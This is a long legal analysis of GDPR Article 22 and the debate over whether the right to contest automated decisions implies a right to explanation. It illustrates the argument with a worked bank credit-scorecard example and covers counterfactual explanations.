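# The right to contest automated decisions under EU data protection law, and whether it implies a duty to explain them

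## What the GDPR says about automated decisions

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law, in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. For most of the decisions it permits, the person affected has a right to contest the outcome. The article does not mention an explanation, and lawyers have argued since 2016 over whether an organisation that must let someone contest a decision must also explain how it made that decision.

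When a customer applies for a loan on a bank's website, a program may compute a credit score and the site may refuse the loan seconds later, without any employee reviewing the decision. Several provisions of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) apply. Article 22 determines whether the bank may leave the decision to software and what the customer can do about the refusal. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell the customer about the automation, and Article 15 lets the customer ask about it. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example and contains the word "explanation". Recitals are the numbered passages in the preamble of an EU law. They guide the interpretation of the articles but create no duties of their own.

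The GDPR calls the customer the data subject and the bank the controller, meaning the company or authority that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A controller has one month to respond to a data subject's request, and can take two more if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. A customer who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the supervisory authority, the independent national regulator, and can challenge its decision in court. A national court that is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, through a preliminary reference. The CJEU interprets the law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the case.

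Complaining to a supervisory authority and then going to court can be slow. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She complained to the supervisory authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the CJEU in October 2021. The CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023.

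### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. There must be a decision about the person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, reliability or economic situation. The bank's refusal meets all three conditions on almost any reading. Harder cases depend on what "decision" and "solely" mean, and the GDPR defines neither.

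Under Article 22(2), the rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank would normally rely on contract or consent, and both have weak points. Nišević, Sears and colleagues, in *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR*, point out that the words "entering into" seem to allow automation before any contract exists. The bank can invoke this exception even if it refuses the applicant and no contract is ever made. They also doubt the value of consent, because people may not understand the consequences of an automated decision even when these are clearly described.

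Article 22(3) contains the right to contest. It requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to take "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. These measures must include "at least" the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The words "at least" mean the controller may owe more, but the paragraph lists no other measures.

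The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply to automated decisions authorised by law. Article 22(2)(b) instead requires the authorising law itself to lay down suitable measures, but the GDPR does not list any. Someone refused housing benefit by a program under a national statute therefore has to look in that statute for a right to contest the decision, and the safeguards may differ between countries.

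Article 22(4) adds a limit for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories: data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Even a decision that falls under one of the exceptions may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must exist in either case. Nišević and colleagues note that the list omits gender, age, financial situation and location, although people suffer discrimination on those grounds too. Article 22(4) therefore does not prevent a credit model from using an applicant's age.

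### The duty to inform, and one phrase in Recital 71

Three provisions outside Article 22 use the same wording to require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making of this kind exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and state the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. They differ in timing. Under Article 13(2)(f), the bank must provide this information when it collects data from the customer, which in our example is before the program has decided anything. Article 14(2)(g) covers data from other sources, such as a credit agency, and gives the controller a reasonable period of at most one month, or less if it contacts the person or passes the data on sooner. Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, which the customer can invoke at any time, including after a refusal.

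None of the three provisions refers to the reasons for an individual decision. Recital 71, however, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among its safeguards, along with specific information, human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to challenge the decision. Article 22(3) repeats the last three of these but omits the explanation.

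Scholars disagree about what follows from the omission, and some, including Selbst and Powles, base a right to explanation on Articles 13 to 15 instead. Recital 71 also says that automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child", which no article repeats. The EU's data protection regulators did not treat this as an absolute ban, because it is missing from Article 22, but they still advised controllers that, as a rule, they should not rely on that article's exceptions to make such decisions about children. On that approach, a recital without a matching article guides interpretation but is not binding.

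### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the idea behind Article 22 to sections 2 and 3 of France's 1978 data protection law. Few other countries copied it at first. It entered EU law in 1995 with Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, at France's insistence according to Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. A directive, unlike a regulation, obliges member states to pass their own laws, and Article 15 required them to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. It covered only processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Whether the GDPR keeps that limit is still disputed.

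The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule in the early 1990s, both of which Bygrave quotes. The first was that a person loses the capacity to influence a decision when powerful institutions make it solely on the basis of that person's "data shadow". The second was that the Commission feared officials in those institutions would defer to a computer's output because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and give up their own responsibility.

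Article 12(a) of the directive, a forerunner of today's information duties, gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated processing, at least for the decisions that Article 15 covered. Bygrave concluded that organisations would have to understand the logic of their own systems, document it and keep the documentation at hand. The documentation would have to cover at least the categories of data and the role each played in the decision. In his reading, a person who successfully objected could make the controller review its criteria critically, but could not make it change them.

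Member states implemented Article 15 of the 1995 directive in different ways. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland prohibited the automated decisions it covered, the United Kingdom gave people a right to object to them, and Italy combined the two approaches. The drafting of the GDPR did little to resolve these differences. The Commission proposed a rule on measures based on profiling, the European Parliament changed it to a right to object to profiling, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, returned to wording close to the 1995 text. The drafting also added explicit consent to the exceptions.

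### The regulators' guidelines

The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) set out how the EU's data protection regulators understood Article 22 shortly before the GDPR took effect. The regulators issued them through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, and lawyers often cite them as WP251. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they fill in much of what the article leaves open.

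Under the Working Party's reading of "solely", a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply whatever the system produces. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires that the person consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a program recommends refusing a loan, Article 22 does not apply when a loan officer weighs other factors before deciding, but it does apply when the officer clicks "confirm" on every recommendation. It is much harder to tell whether it applies when staff occasionally overrule the system.

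The Working Party counted the cancellation of a contract or the denial of child benefit as legal effects. It said that decisions on credit, health services, jobs or university admission could have similarly significant effects, but that most targeted advertising would not. It read the contract exception narrowly and did not consider automation "necessary" if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. It suggested that automation might be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post. For decisions under an authorising law, the Working Party also wanted human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision as a minimum, which goes further than the wording of Article 22(3).

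In one worked example, a lender rejects an application because of a credit score. Even if the score came from an outside agency, the lender must be able to explain it and the rationale behind it, though it need not disclose the full algorithm. The lender should state the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it matters. These might include the answers on the application form, earlier arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. The lender should also give contact details for anyone who wants the refusal reconsidered.

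It is less clear how much this tells the customer about her own refusal, because the guidelines support two readings. When discussing Articles 13 and 14, the Working Party asked for enough information for people "to understand the reasons for the decision". On Article 15, it wrote that the controller owes information about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and it called for general information on the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". A customer could learn from this that arrears weigh heavily in the bank's model and still not know whether arrears led to her refusal. Yet the Working Party also said that the safeguards depend on understanding, because people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". It did not explain how aggregate information would give them that understanding.

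### A prohibition, or a right to invoke

The Working Party also took a position on the older question of whether Article 22(1), which uses the word "right", is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. Suppose the bank has no valid exception, because the automation is not necessary for the contract, no law authorises it and the customer has not consented. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, every automated refusal breaks the law, even if no one complains, and the bank risks a fine. If it is a right that people must invoke, the bank may keep using the program and must have a person decide only when a customer asks for it.

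The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a prohibition. Its best argument is that if the provision only gave people a right to object, the exception for explicit consent would be unnecessary, because those content with an automated decision could simply not object. It also relied on Recital 71, under which such decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that they are otherwise not allowed.

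Thouvenin and colleagues defend the opposite reading, which they acknowledge is a minority view. The text uses the word "right" in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the article is in a chapter on the rights of the data subject. They argue that the EU would have written an explicit ban if it had wanted one, as it did in the directive on data protection in law enforcement, which has the same date as the GDPR and tells member states to prohibit such decisions. They also find it odd that Articles 13 and 14 require notice of decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)" if that paragraph forbids them. This point seems weaker than they suggest, since Article 22(1) is where the GDPR describes the type of decision, and the cross-reference may only identify it. They concede that the consent exception is a powerful argument against them. Their deciding argument is about purpose. They see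 no reason to assume that automated decisions are generally worse than human ones, and they read the Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act as a sign that the EU meant to permit and even encourage such systems.

By 2022, however, an Austrian federal court and two Dutch district courts had called Article 22(1) a prohibition, though none gave reasons. In December 2023 the CJEU's press release on its SCHUFA judgment described automated individual decisions as "prohibited in principle" by the GDPR. Ireland's Data Protection Commission likewise tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that such processing is permitted only under one of the three exceptions. The wording of Article 22 may change, since the European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up in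 *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025).

Under the prohibition reading, the customer who was refused a loan can challenge the refusal in two ways. She can argue that the bank had no valid exception, which would make the automated refusal unlawful from the start, and its merits would hardly matter. If the bank did have a valid exception, she can contest the decision under Article 22(3), but she has to persuade a human reviewer that the program got her case wrong.

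## The dispute over Recital 71 and a right to explanation

The phrase "right to explanation" entered the debate through a short paper, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016). Goodman and Flaxman wrote it for a machine learning workshop held in New York in June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR. They summarised the new law and said it would create a right to explanation, under which users could ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Journalists, researchers and public bodies repeated the claim, and lawyers began to check it against the text of the GDPR.

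Goodman and Flaxman's legal argument takes up only a few sentences. They looked at the safeguards a controller must provide for automated decisions, rather than the duties to notify people and give them access to their data. The article they were reading listed only human intervention as a safeguard, so they turned to the recitals, which give the data subject a right to "an explanation of the decision reached after [algorithmic] assessment" (their brackets).

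The paper quotes the wrong Article 11. The text it attributes to the GDPR begins "Member States shall provide", as a directive would, and matches Article 11 of the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, which the UK's legislation website carries under the heading *Chapter II Principles* (2020). That article guarantees only human intervention, so the paper's argument omits the right to contest in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. The paper also bases a binding right on a recital, despite its earlier statement that the preamble "is not itself law".

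Later versions of *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making* dropped Recital 71 and relied on the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Articles 13 and 14 require. They also softened the 2016 claim that the law "will" create a right to explanation. The abstract of the 2017 journal version says the law "may also effectively create" one.

Goodman and Flaxman meant something fairly modest by an explanation. At a minimum, they wrote, it should show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for instance which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. A bank could answer both questions without looking at any individual customer's file. In the abstract, Goodman and Flaxman had promised people an explanation of a decision about them, but the explanation they described in the body of the paper was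 of a model. Much of the later dispute concerns this difference.

### One refused loan, before and after the decision

The best-known denial came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They thought people were using "explanation" to mean several things, and they drew two distinctions.

The first distinction is between explaining system functionality and explaining specific decisions. An explanation of system functionality covers how a program works in general, including the data it considers, its criteria or decision tree, and the likely consequences of its output. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, including the weight the program gave to each feature of the person's case. The second distinction is between explanations a controller gives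 before the program decides (*ex ante*) and those it gives afterwards (*ex post*).

Suppose the bank that refused our customer a loan uses a simple scorecard. Every applicant starts with 60 points, gains 20 for a permanent job and loses 25 for each missed payment in the past two years. The program approves anyone with at least 50. The customer has a permanent job, but her file shows two missed payments, so she scores 30 and the program refuses her.

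Before she applies, the bank can explain the system by telling her that it considers employment and missed payments and that a low score leads to a refusal. After the refusal, the bank can also explain the specific decision: she scored 30, her two missed payments lowered her score by 50 points, and with only one she would have scored 55 and received the loan. If one of those missed payments is an error in a credit agency's records, this second explanation is far more useful to her because it shows that correcting the error would change the result.

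Wachter and colleagues argued that nobody can explain a specific decision before the program has made it, except when the controller fully discloses a simple model and people can predict their own results. This scorecard would qualify for that exception. Wachter and colleagues also argued that journalists and researchers had in mind a right to an explanation of a specific decision after it was made, but that the GDPR grants only a right to a general account of the system, which they called a "right to be informed".

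Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), rejected both distinctions. They pointed out that most machine learning models are deterministic once built, so the same input always gives the same output, and that no model has special rules for a particular case. Anyone with a complete explanation of the system therefore needs only the customer's data to explain why the bank refused her, and she already has those data or can request them. They rejected the distinction of timing on the same ground. A program can process the data and reveal the result before the bank issues its final decision, so an explanation of that result need not wait for the decision.

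This is correct for the scorecard, because the customer can work out the 30 herself from the table of points. But neither side thinks the GDPR obliges the bank to hand over its complete model, and Selbst and Powles accept that trade secrecy could prevent it. If the bank may disclose less, the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision matters again. "We consider employment and missed payments" is a true description of the system, but it does not explain why the program refused her. Selbst and Powles reply that such a list would not be much of an explanation, and that the average importance of each feature would explain nothing to a customer with an unusual file. That seems right, but their case then depends on what "meaningful" requires, and the model's determinism does little to support it.

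### Whether a recital can fill out an article

Wachter and colleagues examined three places where a right to explanation of specific decisions might be found: the safeguards in Article 22(3), the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14, and the right of access in Article 15. On the safeguards, they noted that only Recital 71 expressly mentions an explanation, and that the Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They saw no ambiguity in Article 22(3) for a recital to resolve, so on their reading a controller that provides the three safeguards listed there has complied.

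They also appealed to legal certainty. A right of the data subject normally corresponds to a duty of the controller, and regulators can fine controllers that neglect their duties. They argued that fining a company for breaching a duty that no legislator had clearly laid down would conflict with the right to a fair trial and the rule of law.

*Casa Fleischhandels* rules out the first version of Goodman and Flaxman's argument, in which the recital created the right by itself. But a court may still use the recital to interpret Article 22(3), which is what recitals are for. The article lists three clear safeguards as part of a broader duty to take "suitable measures". That phrase is open to interpretation, and the words "at least" show that the list is not exhaustive. A court could therefore rely on Recital 71 to find that suitable measures include an explanation without departing from the case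 law. Wachter and colleagues accepted that later judgments might interpret "suitable measures" this way, and denied only that the article already required an explanation.

Their point about fines is less persuasive as a general objection, since the GDPR also lets regulators fine controllers for breaching principles as broad as fairness and transparency. It would be stronger if a controller had fully complied with Article 22(3) and faced a large fine for omitting a safeguard found only in the preamble.

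Selbst and Powles argued that a right to explanation comes from Articles 13 to 15, with Article 22 and Recital 71 only supporting it. They thought the right could not be derived from Article 22 itself, because the article describes its safeguards mainly by their purpose and neither endorses nor excludes an explanation. A 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs gave the recital a larger role, treating the explanation of a specific decision as an "extra safeguard" in addition to the three in Article 22.

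### What the drafts show

Wachter and colleagues also argued that the legislators deliberately left a right to an explanation out of Article 22. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no such right. In November 2013, a European Parliament report proposed adding one to the article itself, which would have entitled people to a human assessment and an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". The Council's December 2014 text included the three safeguards now in Article 22(3) in the article, but put the explanation in the accompanying recital. The final GDPR keeps the Council's arrangement.

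Selbst and Powles found this history inconclusive. The negotiators started from the 1995 directive and made and rejected many proposals, so their failure to agree on one addition may reveal little about what they intended. The negotiators may also have thought that Articles 12 to 15 already covered explanation.

Wachter and colleagues have the stronger argument on the narrow point. The Council deliberately moved the words about an explanation to a recital, which EU legislators know does not bind anyone directly. But the legislators could have deleted those words and instead kept them as guidance on the safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that they wanted no explanation at all. The drafts are good evidence that an explanation is not part of the fixed minimum in Article 22(3), but much weaker evidence that it can never be a "suitable measure".

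The move also made the phrase "such assessment" ambiguous. In the Parliament's draft, it clearly meant the human assessment mentioned just before it. In Recital 71, it follows a reference to human intervention instead. Goodman and Flaxman took the phrase to mean the algorithm's assessment. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), a paper on explanations where the parties' interests conflict, describes the recital as giving a right to an explanation after human review.

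The difference is considerable for the customer. If the assessment is the program's, the recital supports an explanation of the automatic refusal, which she could use when she asks an employee to review her case. If it is the employee's, the bank would explain its decision only after the employee had finished the review. The customer could then use the explanation before a supervisory authority or a court, but not to persuade the employee. The drafting history favours the second reading, which is a problem for everyone who treats the recital as plainly referring to an explanation of the program's decision, including Wachter and colleagues.

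### Whether Article 15 must mean the same as Articles 13 and 14

The customer might have a stronger claim under the information duties in Articles 13 and 14, which are binding. Wachter and colleagues argue that these duties are of limited use to her because the bank gives notice before there is any refusal for it to explain. They acknowledge that the later deadline in Article 14 makes this less clear for data obtained from sources other than the customer. They also note that both articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards.

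Article 15 was harder for them, because the customer can still invoke it after the refusal. Wachter and colleagues offered several textual reasons why the bank would still owe her only a general account:

- Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which in their view covers system functionality only.
- The phrase "envisaged consequences" looks to the future, and the German version refers to consequences that the controller intends.
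- Recital 71 uses different words, "an explanation of the decision reached", for an explanation of a specific decision, and it would be odd for the drafters to use two formulas for the same thing.

They conceded that the wording alone could not settle the matter, so they looked at how member states had applied the right to know the "logic involved" under the 1995 directive. In France and the United Kingdom, controllers had to disclose the factors they considered, but not the exact weight of each. German law had separate rights to know the "logical structure" of the processing and to know the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision. They reasoned that the second right would have been unnecessary if the first had already included reasons.

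The court decisions they found were less helpful. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the credit agency SCHUFA did not have to disclose its scoring formula, the weights in it or its comparison groups. But the court also found that there had been no automated decision, because a human had made the actual decision. Most Austrian decisions required only an account of how the system worked. In 2007, however, the Austrian Data Protection Commission stated that a person could also learn the criteria and their weights, so far as trade secrets allowed. This statement was hypothetical, because the applicant had not invoked the relevant provision.

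Selbst and Powles dismissed this survey because it relied on two member states' non-binding interpretations of little-used provisions, which the GDPR had since replaced. The survey is thin evidence, and part of it can be used to argue the opposite. German commentators thought that a short statement of the main reason would satisfy the separate right to reasons, while the scoring formula stayed secret. A bank can therefore explain a refusal without publishing its model, which weakens the argument that protecting trade secrets means giving people only general descriptions.

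The two sides also disagreed about whether the GDPR had added anything to the directive. The directive gave people "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing of data", while the GDPR gives them "meaningful information" about that logic, along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR's longer wording as narrower because it refers to the future. Selbst and Powles called it "unfathomable" that a law meant to strengthen people's rights should offer them less explanation than its predecessor. The GDPR's general aim supports their view, but it is too broad to show how much detail one phrase requires.

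More importantly, they object that the argument about Article 15 is circular. Wachter and colleagues limited Articles 13 and 14 to general information because no decision exists when the controller gives notice. They then applied the same limit to Article 15 because the wording is the same, although the reason for the limit does not apply there.

Identical words in one law should normally have the same meaning, and Wachter and colleagues could fairly start from that presumption. But the same meaning can require different information at different times. A bank that must state "the balance of the account" will give one figure before a payment and another after it. Likewise, information about the "logic involved" can only be general before the program has run, but afterwards it may include the customer's two missed payments. Of the two phrases, only "envisaged consequences" refers to the future.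 The purpose of access also supports the customer's case. Under Recital 63, access is meant to let people be aware of the processing of their data and verify that it is lawful, and a notice written before she applied would not let her check much about her own refusal.

The Article 29 Working Party's draft guidelines of October 2017 support the narrower reading more than Selbst and Powles allowed. The Working Party stated that controllers should already have provided the Article 15(1)(h) information under Articles 13 and 14, which Selbst and Powles cited to show that timing makes no difference. But if a notice given before the decision satisfies Article 15, that article can hardly require the reasons for the decision, unless a good account of the system always reveals those reasons, as Selbst and Powles argued.

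### Information a customer can use

Both sides had to explain what "meaningful" adds, and Selbst and Powles gave the fuller answer. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed to test it by what it enables her to do, such as contesting the decision. At a minimum, they argued, she must understand enough to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, should be able to tell from the explanation whether she has a claim.

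They preferred this practical test to one based on autonomy, although they thought both mattered. People differ in how much explanation they need to feel in control of their lives, and a court would find it hard to weigh that vague interest against a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets. They also resisted fixed rules about content, because a rule that every explanation must state the principal factors in a decision might exclude complex neural networks that a controller could usefully explain in some other way. They supported this flexibility by pointing out that the French and Dutch versions of the GDPR call for "useful" information, while the German word *aussagekräftig* is closer to "informative".

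The bank would pass this test if it told our customer how much her two missed payments had counted against her, but not if it told her only that it considers employment and missed payments. The test assumes that Articles 13 to 15 exist partly to help people use Article 22(3), a link that Wachter and colleagues said the GDPR does not make. Article 12 supplies much of that link by obliging controllers to facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights, including those in Article 22, and to communicate in an intelligible form.

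Selbst and Powles accepted that general information was enough if the customer could use it, so they did not claim that she must always receive an individual explanation. They left open whether "envisaged consequences" means only what follows from the program's result, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate, or also narrows the "logic" to how the system treats the particular person. The second reading would require an individual explanation every time. Their position is therefore closer to that of Wachter and colleagues than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both articles accept that the GDPR requires some explanation of how the system works, and Wachter and colleagues call their right to be informed a limited right to explanation. Part of the dispute was about the title of Wachter and colleagues' article, which Selbst and Powles expected the first company sued under these provisions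 to cite in its defence.

A third article from 2017, Malgieri and Comandé's *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, instead described the problem with automated decisions as a lack of "readability" and "legibility" for the individuals concerned. It discussed algorithms that decide on mortgages, set insurance prices or exploit the weaknesses of particular consumers. The people concerned often do not know about these algorithms and could not understand them if they did. With machine learning, even the controller may not understand them.

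The term "legibility" usefully separates disclosure from understanding. A bank could publish every parameter of a neural network without helping its customers understand it, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 12. But the term does not specify what has to be legible. A general description of the scorecard can be clear without mentioning one customer's missed payments, so the choice between explaining the system and explaining the decision remains. The requirement that people be able to understand also means that a controller must know its own criteria in order to tell people what they are. To that extent, its algorithm cannot be a "black box", as the Oxford post concluded from the duty to inform.

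### The dispute before the Court of Justice ruled

In November 2017 Wachter and Mittelstadt, now writing with Chris Russell, cited both replies in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* but repeated their view that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. They proposed explanations that do not require looking inside the model.

In their first article, however, Wachter and colleagues listed four ways in which a right to have specific decisions explained might still arise. Member states could legislate for one, or controllers could offer one voluntarily. Courts could read it into Article 22(3), for example on the ground that people cannot contest decisions they do not understand, or into the right of access in Article 15. They considered the two judicial routes the most plausible, although elsewhere in the article they called a broad reading of Article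 15 unlikely. Their claim that the right "does not exist" was about the law in 2017, and they expected interpretation to continue.

Others asked how useful and practical a right to explanation would be, questions that arise whichever side is right about the recital. Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), doubted that explanations were the remedy people most needed. Brkan, in *Do algorithms rule the world?* (2019), thought that the right would in principle fit the GDPR's aim of transparency, but asked what exactly a controller would have to reveal and how anyone could explain an algorithm's decision.

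The regulators' final guidelines of February 2018 did not end the argument because they supported both readings. In 2022 *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* still described a "vivid academic debate" over the recital. It also treated it as an open question whether Article 15 might require more than Articles 13 and 14 despite the identical wording. Few disputed that any right to explanation would cover only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the GDPR gives nobody a general right to have algorithms explained.

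The Court of Justice did not address Article 15(1)(h) in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which mainly concerned a different question, although the advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules, had hinted at the provision's scope (AlgoSoc, 2024). A second credit case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, raised the issue directly. In September 2024 the advocate general in that case published an opinion that set out to define "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to weigh access to it against trade secrets (BAILII). The Court then held that controllers need not disclose the algorithm but must explain how they used the individual's data, according to Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025).

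## Whether contesting a decision requires an explanation of it

A duty to explain may follow from the right to contest itself, whatever Recital 71 adds. Many lawyers think the right is worth little to someone who does not know why a decision went against them. Applied to the customer whose loan the bank refused, their argument runs as follows:

1. The customer has a right to contest the refusal.
2. To contest it, she needs grounds for saying that it was wrong.
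3. To find grounds, she needs to know the bank's reasons.
4. The bank therefore owes her its reasons.

If the argument works, it also answers the question of timing on which Wachter and colleagues disagreed with Selbst and Powles. Mostowy (2022) points out in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* that the rights in Article 22(3) arise when the controller makes a decision about someone, so an explanation that serves the right to contest would have to concern the customer's own case.

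In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) proposed early in the debate that a right to an explanation could come from the right to contest. They thought Article 22 on its face protected people better than the 1995 directive had, but doubted it would change automated profiling much. Mostowy, who defends the same inference, finds some support for it even among sceptics such as Edwards and Veale, who accepted that some transparency is often essential to mount a challenge but did not apply this to Article 22(3).

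### What it means to contest

The customer has a right to contest only if the bank validly relied on contract or consent. Whether she also needs grounds depends on what "contest" means. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that it must mean more than telling the bank she disagrees, because Article 22(3) already lists the right to express a point of view. Sarra also compares it with the right to object in Article 21. Someone who objects to direct marketing needs no reason, and the controller must stop. But the right to contest applies where the automation is lawful, so the customer has to argue that the decision was wrong and cannot simply complain that it was automated.

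Sarra traces the word "contest" to the Roman *litis contestatio*, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties fixed the terms of their dispute. On this account, Article 22(3) obliges the controller to set up a procedure, faster and less formal than a court's, in which the person can be heard, present evidence and receive an impartial decision. The other safeguards prepare the person to mount a full challenge by providing specific information, the chance to speak to a human, and an explanation. Sarra concludes that the safeguards not listed in Article 22(3) are implied in it, because without them the right to contest would be a mere right to complain.

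The Roman history is weak evidence for the meaning of a law with many equally authentic language versions. The German text uses *Anfechtung*, which is unrelated to the Latin term, and the English version of Recital 71 uses "challenge". The argument from the separate right to express a point of view is better because it relies only on the structure of the paragraph.

Even so, the customer might not have to state her grounds first. When someone objects to processing under Article 21 because of their particular situation, the controller generally has to show compelling grounds for continuing. If the same applied to contesting a decision, the customer could say that the refusal was wrong, and the bank would have to justify it. She would then learn the reasons from the bank's reply, possibly after the review was over. Article 22(3) does not specify who bears the burden of justification.

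### Four ways to challenge one refusal

How much the customer needs to know depends on what she thinks went wrong. Her two missed payments left her with 30 points on the bank's scorecard, and she needed 50.

If one of the missed payments was recorded in error, she can obtain her data under Article 15 and have the mistake corrected under Article 16 without learning anything about the scorecard. This is enough if her file is short. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell note in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a controller with a large file does not have to say which records most influenced its decision, so the person may have to check tens of thousands of items. To contest the refusal on this ground, she needs to know which data counted against her, but not why the bank thinks they matter.

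Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose to give people this information through counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. More formally, the explanation states which values of certain variables led a program to return a score, and which other values would have led to a different score with everything else unchanged. Ideally it changes the values as little as possible, which they call finding the "closest possible world", a term from philosophy.

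Our customer would learn that she would have received the loan with one missed payment instead of two, and which entries to check. Some decisions have several counterfactuals. An applicant with one missed payment and no permanent job scores 35, and would have passed either with a permanent job (55 points) or without the missed payment (60). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving several, because the smallest change is not always the most helpful to know. The bank does not have to reveal its points or its threshold. The method also works for a neural network whose internal workings nobody can follow, because a counterfactual describes only how the result depends on facts about the applicant.

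The customer may instead object that the program used an irrelevant factor. Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, gives the example of a credit score that depends on the length of a person's screen name on social media. A counterfactual could show her that a name of a different length would have changed the decision. To argue that the length should not have mattered, she needs the bank's justification, including what the bank thinks the length indicates and how reliably it does so. The GDPR supports this argument because it requires personal data to be relevant to the purpose. Bayamlıoğlu separates this objection from a challenge to the rule that turns a score into a consequence, such as the threshold of 50 points. She could ask why the bank chose 50, but the answer might not help her, because the GDPR contains no comparable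 standard for how much risk a bank should accept.

Someone who contests a decision as discriminatory needs information about other people. Suppose she missed both payments during maternity leave and suspects that the scorecard disadvantages women. The scorecard does not use sex as a factor, so a counterfactual in which only her sex changed would still give 30 points. But EU equality law also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. To show this, she would need figures such as the refusal rates for women and men, which even a complete account of her own score would not contain. Bayamlıoğlu also wants people to be able to ask whether the data used to develop the system were representative of them, which again requires information about others.

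Finally, the program may not have taken her circumstances into account. She may have missed the payments because she was in hospital and have paid on time since, but the scorecard has no field for this. She knows these facts better than the bank does and can report them without an explanation of the decision. But if she doesn't know that missed payments led to the refusal, she may send the bank her payslips instead. The bank would only need to tell her the main factor for her to know which facts to send.

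A customer who needs grounds to contest a decision therefore does not always need the bank's reasons for it. Only the challenge to an irrelevant factor requires those reasons in the full sense, and the discrimination claim requires something that a list of reasons would not supply. But the customer cannot tell which challenge she has until she knows something about the refusal. This seems the best argument for giving every refused applicant at least the data and the main factors that decided the case.

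Bayamlıoğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), allows for such differences by dividing transparency into two layers. Bayamlıoğlu argues that the right to contest is the core remedy in Article 22 and determines how much transparency the GDPR requires. The first layer is information that people can understand, which Articles 13 to 15 partly provide. Providing it may be impossible if the system is too complex, or if disclosure would expose the system to competitors or manipulation. The second layer consists of administrative, procedural and technical measures, including designs that make a model easier to interpret, institutional oversight and scrutiny of the algorithm. Bayamlıoğlu identifies four regulatory options for implementing Article 22, each combining measures from both layers.

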